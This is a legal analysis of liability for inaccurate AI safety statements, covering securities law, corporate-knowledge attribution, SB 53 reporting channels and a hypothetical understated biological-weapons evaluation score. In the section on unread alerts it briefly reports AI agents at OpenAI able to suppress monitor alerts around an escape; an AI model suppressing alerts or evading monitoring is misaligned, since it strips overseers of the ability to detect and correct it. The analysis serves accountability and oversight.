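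Kircher's position is the most dangerous one for the head of an evaluation team. A team head who knows about a scoring anomaly and doesn't tell the reviewers cannot use their approval as a defence.

### WorldCom: when a red flag cancels reliance

The telecommunications company WorldCom raised about $17 billion from two bond sales in 2000 and 2001. It collapsed in 2002 after admitting that it had disguised billions of dollars of running costs as investments. Its underwriters argued that they were entitled to rely on accounts that Arthur Andersen had audited.

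In December 2004 Judge Denise Cote refused to rule for WorldCom's underwriters before trial. An auditor's approval protects an underwriter only if there are no red flags, and she held that a jury could find one in WorldCom's published figures. The company reported spending a noticeably smaller share of its revenue on the use of other carriers' networks than AT&T and Sprint did. All three competed in the same market, so a jury might decide that a prudent banker would have asked why WorldCom's share was lower.

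Judge Cote also took a narrow view of what counts as an expert's work. The auditor had written "comfort letters", which involve much less checking than an audit, about WorldCom's unaudited quarterly figures. The underwriters could not treat those figures as an expert's and had to show that they had investigated for themselves. They settled for about $6 billion in total, so no jury decided whether they had done enough.

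An executive can read a safety evaluation the way Judge Cote thought a banker might read WorldCom's accounts. Suppose rival models of similar general ability had scored around 55% on the hypothetical developer's biological-weapons test. The 31% scored by the developer's own model should then have puzzled anyone who approved the result, even if they had never heard of the engineer's log. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the developer having removed dangerous biology from the training data, but someone needed to ask why the score was so low.

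### When does an honest opinion mislead?

Many safety statements are opinions, and in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) the US Supreme Court explained how section 11 applies to opinions. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers.

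The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can create liability if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false fact. For example, "We believe the model is below the threshold because it scored 31%" contains a false fact if the true score was 58%, so it can create liability despite the words "we believe."

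A company's opinion can also mislead by omission, even if the company believes it. A reasonable investor expects the opinion to have some basis and to fit with what the company knows. If the company leaves out facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with that expectation, the opinion is misleading. The Court gave the example of a company that says its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

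The Court did not require companies to disclose every doubt. In another of its examples, one junior lawyer questions a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. Leaving out the junior lawyer's view would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if that lawyer later proved right.

A reader who finds the sentence "we judge the risk to be low" in a registration statement would assume that the company had investigated the risk with a method capable of finding it, and that the people who did the work broadly agreed. The table applies *Omnicare* to facts the company might have left out. Its answers are predictions, because no court appears to have applied the case to an AI evaluation.

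| Fact left out | Would the sentence probably mislead? |
|---|---|
| Nobody had tested for the risk | Yes |
| The evaluation team rated the risk as moderate, and executives changed the rating without new evidence | Yes |
| The tests covered an older model, and the new one is much more capable | Probably, unless the company had good reason to think the results carried over |
| An outside reviewer doubted that the tests would detect a higher risk | Possibly, depending on how serious the doubt was and whether the company had dealt with it |
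| One researcher disagreed, and senior colleagues considered the objection and rejected it | Probably not |

The hypothetical engineer, like the junior lawyer, is a single employee with a doubt. But nobody had considered the engineer's question, unlike the lawyer's, which six people had considered.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is an example of an outside reviewer expressing doubt. A company that repeated a "low" rating after such a review would be safer if it mentioned the criticism and explained why it disagreed, though it might not have to. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that a drug company had misled investors by expressing optimism about a drug's approval without disclosing regulators' criticism of its trials. The court reasoned that sophisticated investors know that drug companies and regulators go back and forth over trial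 design. Members of the public who read a system card know much less about how evaluators and developers argue, so a court applying SB 53 might be less forgiving.

Justice Scalia agreed with the outcome in *Omnicare* but thought the majority had gone too far. He argued that a company that gives its opinion vouches for its honest belief, not for having done research that meets an outsider's standard. That objection has less force for safety ratings, because the developer has the test logs and the reader sees only the rating.

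### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. It priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion. A company cannot complete such a sale until its registration statement takes effect, so investors can now sue under section 11.

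The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The checking falls to the people who are liable for mistakes, including the 22 underwriters reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). California dropped independent audits from SB 53, but a public offering brings in outsiders who can lose money if a safety statement is wrong. Bankers know little about misaligned models, though they can hire people who know more.

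One passage shows how much the wording of a safety statement can change in two weeks. It concerns the safety-policy threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the versions:

- **October 26:** Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it had happened. It also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
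- **November 2:** It added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **November 10:** In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), it said "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It dropped the sentence about current models.

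The November 2 addition matters legally because a warning that something might happen can mislead readers if it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors' claims against Facebook proceed on that theory, because the company had described misuse of its users' data as a possibility after Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. The investors sued under the anti-fraud rule, which requires scienter, whereas under section 11 an innocent error would be enough. Anthropic removed a possible ground for complaint by admitting that it had previously missed an acceleration.

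The November 10 sentence is an opinion about the future. The threshold is twice the normal pace of progress, so a director who wanted to check the sentence would need the forecasts and the name of whoever made them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. A director should still have asked someone to explain the difference before signing.

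METR, an outside group, calculated that figures in the unredacted August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. A small change in method could move a figure that close to 2 across the threshold. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models, so outside readers cannot check them.

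Wrongly declaring that a safety threshold has been met might get a company sued, because investors could take the declaration as good news. A developer whose AI speeds up its research may get ahead of its rivals, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes this kind of self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan. Overstating an AI's abilities could therefore mislead investors as easily as understating them. Federal law shields many predictions by public companies from private lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

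Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the filing. Tone alone is unlikely to support a claim under section 11, because an investor would need to identify a false statement, or a material fact whose omission made Anthropic's account misleading.

Other safety statements in the prospectus are easy to verify. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A director could confirm the delay from dated records in a few minutes. Under *BarChris*, a director who didn't check would have little excuse if the statement were wrong.

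The potential damages are much larger than the penalties under the state laws. At $83 a share, $81.3 billion comes to about 980 million shares. If the discovery of a false safety statement cut the price to $73, the damages could approach $9.8 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Anthropic could not defend itself against the investors' claims by showing that it had been careful, even if the same evidence excused it under SB 53. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is in a similar position because it sold shares to the public in June.

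No court has found any statement in Anthropic's filing to be false or misleading.

### Certifying a report every quarter or every year

Section 11 covers the sale of new shares. Once a company is public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires its chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. They confirm that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood. They also take responsibility for the company's "disclosure controls", the procedures that bring important information to them, and confirm that they have evaluated how well those procedures work.

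The words "based on my knowledge" allow an executive who knows very little to sign. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005 even though all five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud.

The duty to maintain controls closes part of that gap. In 2019 a journalist told First American Financial, a title insurer, that its website exposed hundreds of millions of customer documents. The company's executives issued public statements about the flaw without knowing that their security staff had found it months earlier and left it unfixed. In 2021 the company paid about $490,000 to settle the SEC's charge that its disclosure controls were inadequate. The SEC did not need to show that the executives had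 lied. The hypothetical developer has the same weakness, because its engineer's warning never reached the people who approved the system card.

Many executives protect themselves by collecting sub-certifications from the managers below them, though Sarbanes-Oxley does not require these. They are useful if the manager who signs has seen the evidence and says what it was. If every manager merely confirms that nobody has reported a problem, they give the chief executive no more assurance than the silence of Raysun's agents in Hong Kong.

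New York's Department of Financial Services requires more. By April 15 each year, a company under its cybersecurity rules must either certify that it materially complied for the previous year or admit that it did not, explain where it fell short and give a timetable for fixing it. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign. They need documents that demonstrate compliance, which the company must keep for five years. In 2021 National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million after certifying compliance for 2019 although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication.

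This is a useful model for AI, and the department could use its rule-making power under the RAISE Act to ask for something similar. The option to admit non-compliance is particularly valuable because it lets an executive with doubts sign an honest document instead of having to sign a false one or refuse to sign.

### Long documents and suppliers' promises

Directors often receive more documents than they can comfortably read. In 2007 the boards of the Australian property group Centro approved annual accounts that presented roughly A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The accounts also left out US$1.75 billion of guarantees that the group had given after its financial year ended. Management had prepared the accounts and PwC had audited them.

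In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Justice Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia held that the directors had breached their duties by relying on that process. They knew or should have known about the debts and guarantees, and a careful reader of the accounts with that knowledge would have seen that something was wrong. He rejected the argument that the board papers were too long and complicated, because a board can control how much information it receives and in what form.

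The penalties were light. The judge fined the former chief executive A$30,000 and banned the former chief financial officer from managing companies for two years, while the non-executive directors received only a formal declaration that they had broken the law.

*Healey* is stricter than *BarChris* about relying on experts, because the Australian directors could not rely on an audit of the figures that were wrong. The two decisions are compatible if the directors' own knowledge was the red flag. An AI developer's board that had discussed a containment failure in July could not then, in September, approve a system card that described its testing as secure, no matter who had reviewed the text.

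Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, relied on a supplier called SABIS, a company in the same banking group. In April 2018 TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system that SABIS had built. The system failed, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Shortly before the move, SABIS had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but much of its letter described what it expected to happen rather than work it had finished. Its readiness also depended on subcontractors, some of which had not confirmed that they were ready.

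The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly. He had accepted the confirmation letter without sufficiently examining the basis for it. The regulator did not accuse him of dishonesty. An AI executive who received a similar letter from a cloud provider about the security of a testing environment would need to ask which parts described completed work and who had tested it.

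### What may a signatory take on trust?

A chief executive cannot rerun every evaluation in a system card, and none of these decisions would require her to. She can leave technical questions to competent people whose job is to answer them, if she has some evidence that they did the job and has noticed nothing that conflicts with their answer. She can rely more heavily on an independent expert who has examined the particular claim and publicly stands behind it.

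The signer cannot take on trust anything she already has reason to doubt. She also should not accept someone's word that a check took place when she could ask to see the record. For the hypothetical system card, that would mean reading the list of unresolved anomalies herself rather than a summary, because whoever wrote the summary might already have decided that the engineer's entry was unimportant.

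She could also have tested the score without knowing any biology. The software had marked 138 of the 200 answers wrong, but 54 of those were right. If she had picked five of the 138 at random and asked a biologist to check them, there would have been a 92% chance that at least one was right. With ten answers, the chance would have been above 99%. This is the sort of easy check that Judge McLean expected of Grant. It would be much less useful for testing a judgement such as "this model could not replace an expert", because biologists themselves might disagree about it.

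How much a person can take on trust also depends on their job. LexPlug's summary of *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* describes a "sliding scale" on which insiders face the strictest standard. At an AI developer, the head of evaluations would have the least excuse for relying on others, because that person can open the logs. An outside director could reasonably rely on the head of evaluations for much of the detail, but would still have to read the system card and ask about anything in it that didn't match what the board had heard.

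## When does a company count as knowing what its employees know?

In the hypothetical case, an engineer logged an anomaly in the scoring software eight days before the developer published its system card, and the people who approved the card never saw the log. Whether the developer itself knew about the anomaly depends on attribution, the rules for when courts treat a person's acts or knowledge as the company's. The developer probably did not know under Britain's traditional rule, but probably did under California's ordinary law of agency.

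SB 53 does not say whose knowledge counts as the company's. The question matters most for good faith, because a company that knows a statement is false cannot make it honestly. It matters less for reasonableness, because a company could fail that test whether or not its employees' knowledge is attributed to it.

The engineer knew only that something in the scoring looked odd, and nobody at the company knew that the true score was 58%. Unless a colleague knew more, even the broadest rule can attribute only the engineer's observation to the developer, and that observation was a reason to investigate.

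### Tesco and the directing mind

In September 1969 a pensioner went to a Tesco supermarket in Northwich to buy washing powder advertised at 2s. 11d. and had to pay 3s. 11d. The evening before, an assistant had found no reduced-price packets left, put out full-price ones and told nobody. The store manager, Mr Clement, was responsible for checking special offers. He wrote "All special offers O.K." in the record book that morning without looking at the shelf, and filled in the entries for earlier days only after an inspector had taken up the complaint.

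In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords overturned Tesco's conviction for a misleading price, for which magistrates had fined it £25. Lord Reid explained that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers act as the company, so their state of mind is the company's. He said the same of anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of its work. The store's manager, Clement, ran one of several hundred stores and took orders from several layers of supervisors, so his carelessness did not count as Tesco's.

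Tesco still had to prove that it had taken all reasonable precautions. It had sent Clement on a six-day management course and a half-day course on the relevant law, and an inspector visited his store every week. Lord Diplock reasoned that a company which sets up proper supervision is performing its duty rather than delegating it, so one supervisor's lapse does not defeat the defence. But Lord Reid warned magistrates not to accept "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it".

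Under *Tesco*, the hypothetical developer did not know what its engineer knew. Its defence would depend on what normally happened to logged anomalies. If a particular person had the job of reading them and usually did so, a court might excuse one lapse. If nobody had that job, the log was a safeguard only on paper. Lord Diplock thought that a company that could not identify who was at fault had revealed a defect in its system.

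The rule seems to favour large companies, whose directors are furthest from the work. Lord Reid replied that Clement was the equivalent of a small shopkeeper and that prosecutors could have charged him personally. That reply does not apply to SB 53, which penalizes developers but not their employees. If a court applied Lord Reid's rule of attribution to SB 53, and the developer had no separate duty to be careful, there might be nobody to penalize for a false statement based on an employee's deception.

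### Meridian and the senior-manager rule

Koo was the chief investment officer of Meridian, a Hong Kong fund manager. He and a colleague secretly used money that Meridian managed to buy a controlling stake in a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required investors to give notice once they knew they held a substantial stake. Meridian's board and managing director didn't know about the purchase, and Meridian gave no notice.

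In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council attributed Koo's knowledge to Meridian. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if the usual rules of attribution would defeat a law's purpose, a court should ask whose knowledge that law was meant to cover. Treating the company as knowing only once its board found out would have rewarded boards for paying little attention to their investment managers.

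SB 53 is meant to give the public and the government accurate information, so a court taking Lord Hoffmann's approach might count what the head of evaluations knew. It would be less likely to count what the engineer knew, because the engineer had no authority over the system card, whereas Koo had authority to make the purchase that triggered the duty. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) notes that most judges and commentators have accepted the approach, but criticizes it as unpredictable. A developer could not be sure in advance whose knowledge would count.

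British courts have also been reluctant to use it in criminal cases. In *R v St Regis Paper* (2011), a technical manager at a paper mill deliberately entered false pollution readings. The Court of Appeal quashed the company's conviction for intentional falsification because the manager was not its directing mind. The case closely resembles one in which an AI developer's evaluation manager invents a test score.

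Parliament has since widened the rule. Section 196 of a 2023 act, *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, makes a company guilty of certain economic crimes, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits one while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to run them. A later act extends the rule to every criminal offence from June 29, 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Having good procedures is no defence, and the crime need not have been meant to benefit the company. As of May 2026, prosecutors had not brought any cases under the 2023 version.

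An AI developer's head of evaluations could well be a senior manager, but the engineer probably is not. The rule also makes the company liable only for an offence that the manager committed. If the head of evaluations honestly believed the 31% score, they committed no fraud, so the rule would not make the company liable, whatever the engineer had noticed.

### The American rule for employers

American law holds companies responsible for the acts of much more junior employees. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction after its managers paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. Under the rule that developed from this case, a company is criminally liable for what any employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company forbade it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals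 court upheld the company's conviction after a purchasing agent threatened a supplier with a boycott, although his superiors had twice told him not to.

Section 2332 of California's Civil Code fits the hypothetical case better. Under it, a company has notice of whatever its agent has notice of and ought, in good faith and with ordinary care, to pass on. An engineer who finds a fault in the software behind a biological-weapons score ought to report it, so the developer would probably have notice of the anomaly from the day the engineer found it. However, no court appears to have applied section 2332 to SB 53.

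Notice of an anomaly does not prove dishonesty, because everyone who wrote and approved the system card may have sincerely believed the score. A court would have to decide whether SB 53's good-faith requirement applies to those people or to the company as a whole. Applying it to those people makes more sense, because a message can fail to reach them without anyone lying. The failure to pass it on is better considered when judging whether the developer acted reasonably, where it would count heavily against the developer.

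### Can a court add together what employees know?

Suppose the engineer had known that the software sometimes rejected correct answers, and a biologist at the company had noticed that the model gave good answers to dozens of the questions it supposedly got wrong. If the two had never spoken, neither would have known that the published score was false. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a court could combine what they knew and conclude that the company knew the score was false.

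The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. According to LexPlug's study aid on the case, a customer named James McDonough visited one branch 31 times between May 1983 and July 1984 to withdraw large sums. He used several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports at the time.

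The trial judge told the jury to add up what the bank's employees knew, so that if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide their work into small pieces and should not escape liability just because no single employee sees the whole. The jury still had to find that the bank had broken the law wilfully, but it could infer wilfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

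Hagemann and Grinstein criticized the doctrine in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), arguing that later lawyers had read far too much into the case, which they saw as mainly about a bank that avoided learning the truth. In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected the doctrine for the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false payment claims to the government.

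SAIC, the company in that case, had contracts to advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on a possible rule about recycling radioactive materials (Gibson Dunn, 2010). The government accused it of seeking payment while hiding conflicts of interest. A jury found against SAIC after the judge told jurors to consider the employees' collective knowledge, but the appeals court threw out the verdict of about $6.5 million. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes the court's objection to proving fault by combining "scraps of innocent knowledge" held by different officials.

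The two courts were worried about different dangers. A company can protect itself by keeping its employees from sharing information if courts never combine what those employees know. But always combining it can make a company guilty of fraud when its employees were all honest and just didn't talk to each other. For safety statements, the second danger seems greater. SB 53 already lets a court penalize poor communication as unreasonable, so there is little need to treat it as dishonesty too.

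### Whose intent counts in a securities case?

Investors who sue a company for securities fraud must show that it acted with scienter, meaning that it intended to deceive or was reckless about the truth. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX have sold shares to the public, this requirement applies to lawsuits over what they tell the market about safety. Appeals courts disagree about whose state of mind counts as the company's.

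In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked only at the people who made or approved a statement or who supplied information or wording for it. Under this test, the hypothetical engineer's knowledge would count if the engineer had sent the 31% figure to the people writing the system card, but not if the engineer had only maintained the software.

In *Teamsters v. Dynex* (2008), the Second Circuit accepted that investors could sometimes show a company's scienter without proving it against any named individual. It still rejected the complaint because the investors had not identified internal reports that contradicted the company's public statements about its loans.

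In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote that if General Motors announced it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, a court could infer fraud without knowing who was responsible, because someone senior must have known. A developer that claimed to monitor every test run when it had no monitoring system would be in a similar position. But Posner did not consider it fraud when a junior employee's mistake ends up in an executive's statement and the executive is at worst careless for not catching it. The hypothetical developer's 31% score is almost exactly this second example.

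The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, considered a case in which a warning did reach top executives. In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data to outside developers for three years. Google had kept only two weeks of the relevant activity logs, so it could only estimate that the flaw had affected hundreds of thousands of people. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would bring immediate attention from regulators and almost guarantee that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress.

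According to the investors' complaint, Pichai read the memo in early April. On April 23 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in a report signed by its chief executive, Larry Page, that there had been "no material changes" to its risk factors. The complaint did not directly allege that Page had read the memo, but *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Ikuta, 2021) found a strong inference that Pichai had told him about it. Pichai reported to Page, and the two had allegedly approved a plan to close the consumer version of Google+ because of the problems in the memo. Judge Ikuta thought it implausible that Pichai had hidden such a serious problem from his superior. Page's knowledge therefore counted as Alphabet's.

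The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it assumed the investors' allegations were true. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

Alphabet argued that it had already fixed the flaw. The court replied that the fix did not remove the consequences of exposing users' data for three years, and that Google's inability to measure the damage was itself a sign of serious problems with its security controls. A developer that deletes its evaluation logs should not expect to benefit from not knowing how many scores were wrong.

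In the hypothetical case, nobody sent a memo. The engineer's log alone would probably not establish scienter under *Alphabet*, but a one-page summary sent to the chief executive might.

### Australia and the European Union

In *Commonwealth Bank v Kojic* (2016), a couple who had borrowed for a property venture accused their bank of unconscionable conduct. The trial judge found against the bank by combining what two of its officers knew. The Full Federal Court reversed the decision because neither officer had behaved unconscionably, and combining their knowledge did not change that.

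Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes that a company reveals what it intends and knows through the policies and practices it adopts and keeps using. Under this theory, which she calls "systems intentionality", a court would ask what the company's way of working was designed to do, or what it obviously did, instead of searching for one guilty employee.

*Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) shows why the theory is attractive. An Australian college recruited students for online courses, and many of them paid with government loans. The college used to call new recruits to check that they were suitable, and to withdraw inactive students before they incurred the debt. It dropped both safeguards and continued to claim fees for students who did little or no study. The High Court of Australia upheld a finding that this system was unconscionable. Removing the safeguards showed more about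 the college's purpose than any employee's thoughts could. But the consumer law the court applied expressly covers systems of conduct, so the decision does not create a general rule about corporate knowledge.

Under Bant's theory, the hypothetical developer's history would matter. If the company had once required someone to clear every logged anomaly before publication, then dropped that requirement so it could release models faster, a court could say that it had chosen to publish scores with unresolved faults. One overlooked entry in a system that normally worked would not show such a choice. But a badly designed system can be mistaken for a cynical choice, since a start-up with no procedure for anomalies may simply not have thought of one.

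European data protection law avoids most of these problems. Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a landlord, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. German law seemed to require the authority to trace the violation to a particular person in a leading position. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the authority did not have to do this. A company is responsible for violations by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, even if its management did not take part in them or know about them. The authority still has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

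Article 101 of the AI Act uses the same two standards of fault, so the European Commission could make a similar argument against an AI developer. It could argue that the hypothetical developer was negligent to give a regulator a score from software with an unexplained fault, without having to prove that the directors knew about the log. However, the Court was interpreting data protection law and has not yet decided whether the same approach applies to Article 101.

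### The engineer's log under each rule

The table shows the predicted results of applying the rules to the original facts, in which the engineer logged an anomaly and nobody else knew about it.

| Rule | Whose knowledge counts | Did the developer know of the anomaly? |
|---|---|---|
| *Tesco* (UK) | The board, top officers and people with full delegated discretion | No |
| *Meridian* (UK) | The people whose knowledge the particular law is meant to cover | Possibly, but the head of evaluations is a likelier candidate than the engineer |
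| Senior-manager rule (UK) | A senior manager who has committed an offence | No |
| Civil Code section 2332 (California) | Any agent who ought to pass the information on | Probably yes |
| *Bank of New England* (US) | All employees, added together | Yes |
| *Southland* (US) | People who made, approved or supplied material for the statement | Only if the engineer supplied the score |
| *Dynex* and *Tellabs* (US) | Sometimes unnamed senior staff who must have known | Probably not |
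| *Alphabet* (US) | Senior controlling officers | No, unless someone told them |
| *Kojic* (Australia) | Individual employees, without combining innocent knowledge | Probably not in a way that shows dishonesty |
| Systems intentionality (Australia) | The company's policies and practices | Depends on how it usually treated anomalies |
| *Deutsche Wohnen* (EU) | Anyone acting for the company; negligence is enough | The Commission may not need to prove it |

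If the chief executive had read an emailed warning from the engineer, the developer would have known about the anomaly under almost all of these rules. It still would not have known that the score was wrong, but publishing 31% without asking about the warning would look reckless, particularly in a statement about biological weapons.

### How SB 53 sends warnings upward

California's SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer's leaders to remain unaware of employees' safety concerns, though it does not choose between these rules. The developer must give certain employees a way to report safety concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

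Once a report reaches the directors, the company knows about it even under *Tesco*. The report is also a dated record of what the directors received. They would struggle to excuse themselves by saying they had not read it, because the Australian court in *Healey* had little sympathy for directors who found their board papers too long.

The report does not have to go to an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. This protects the investigation, but it could also keep a warning from the person about to sign a system card. A chief executive accused of rushing an evaluation might honestly say that nobody had shown her the complaint, but the company could not say this, because the other directors would have seen it.

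The channel might not have helped the hypothetical engineer. It is open only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude someone who maintains general scoring software. Other employees can still rely on California's ordinary whistleblower law. The engineer would also have had to believe in good faith that the information indicated a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer had violated the act. Before publication there was no false statement to report, and an odd result in a log is weak evidence of such a danger.

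Quarterly reports to directors may also come too late. If the developer shared them once every 91 days, and the engineer could have made the discovery at any point in that period, there was only about a 9% chance that a report was due in the eight days before publication. The reports are therefore more useful for stopping a developer from repeating a false score than for stopping its first publication. A routine fault needs a faster route to the people approving the system card, and SB 53 leaves the developer to design one.

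### Is an unread alert knowledge?

Suppose an automated monitor, rather than an engineer, had flagged the scoring anomaly, and nobody had opened the alert. The developer's computers would have held the warning, but no person would have known about it.

Most of the rules above would not treat this as knowledge, because they attribute a person's state of mind to a company and software is not a person. American agency law likewise does not treat software as an agent. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a trader knew when its program made trades at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program, rather than at anything the program itself might be said to know. The people who set up an automated monitor know that it may raise an alert, but they don't know about a particular alert until they see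 it.

This gives developers a strange advantage if they replace human monitors with software and stop reading its output. Under California's Civil Code, a company may have notice of a fault that a human monitor sees, but it may not have notice of one that only the software detects.

American commercial law has a sensible rule for a similar problem. Under section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs many business transactions, an organization has notice of information once it reaches the person handling the transaction, or would have reached them if the organization had been diligent. Diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information, and staff who reasonably follow them. The rule does not apply to system cards, but a court could borrow the idea. A company would then have notice of an alert that sat unread because nobody had the job of reading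 it, but not of one that a reasonable routine had missed.

Without such a rule, an unread alert is mainly evidence of negligence. In 2013 Target's security software raised alarms as hackers prepared to steal customers' card details, but the retailer did not stop them. A federal judge later let banks sue Target for negligence, partly because they alleged that it had failed to act on warning signs.

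The developer's degree of negligence would depend on how many alerts its monitor usually raised and how many of those were real. If the monitor raised 10,000 alerts a week and five were real, nobody could expect staff to investigate each one with equal care. But staff could still sort the alerts by seriousness and read every one that affected a score in a forthcoming system card. A developer that raised the alert threshold to reduce false alarms should be able to show that it had checked what the higher threshold would miss.

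In California's case against OpenAI, evidence about whether anyone read an alert could help show that the company ignored signs of the escape or that it merely missed them. If an agent had suppressed the alert, as some of OpenAI's internal agents were able to do, the question would be whether the company should have foreseen that and protected the monitor.

### Choosing not to look

Any rule that depends on what a company knows gives it some reason to avoid learning bad news. American courts respond with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it.

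In the leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha copied everything except the cosmetic features of a French rival's deep fryer. Pentalpha had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own product infringed any patents, without telling him that the product was a copy. The lawyer did not find the rival's patent and reported no problem.

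Under the Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. Pentalpha met both requirements, partly because its chief executive could give no good reason for withholding information from the lawyer other than being able to deny knowledge later.

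An AI developer could do something similar by asking an outside reviewer to approve its test results while withholding the list of known anomalies. An executive would probably also qualify if she strongly suspected that the biological-weapons score was wrong and told staff not to send her any more scoring reports until after the release. The executives in the hypothetical case would not qualify, because they did not suspect a problem.

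The doctrine does not cover an executive who, before any particular problem exists, arranges never to hear about problems. She might route all anomaly reports to a team with no power to delay a release, and a year later sincerely approve a false score. She has no specific suspicion that she is avoiding confirming. In a securities fraud case, that arrangement could protect her and perhaps the company. Under SB 53 it should not, because the developer must also show that its statement was reasonable, and a court can count the design of the reporting system against the developer even if no one at the top knew what the engineer had found.

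## How did companies in other industries come to misreport safety?

In the four episodes below, the companies already had the correct information when they made misleading statements. At Cruise, it never reached the person writing a report to the regulator. The SEC said Boeing's chief executive had it but approved a reassuring press release anyway. The SEC made a similar allegation against the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, but dropped the case before trial. Facebook and General Electric gave the European Commission wrong answers about technology that their staff knew about.

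### Cruise: a hundred people knew, and a paralegal wrote the report

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators.

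At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer named Matt Wood posted in Cruise's incident channel that the car had moved again after the collision. According to the blogger Luu's notes on the investigation, 77 people were in the channel at the time. A video showing the dragging had been ready since 2:14, but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until it finished processing the rest of the car's data at 6:28. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company began briefing officials that morning.

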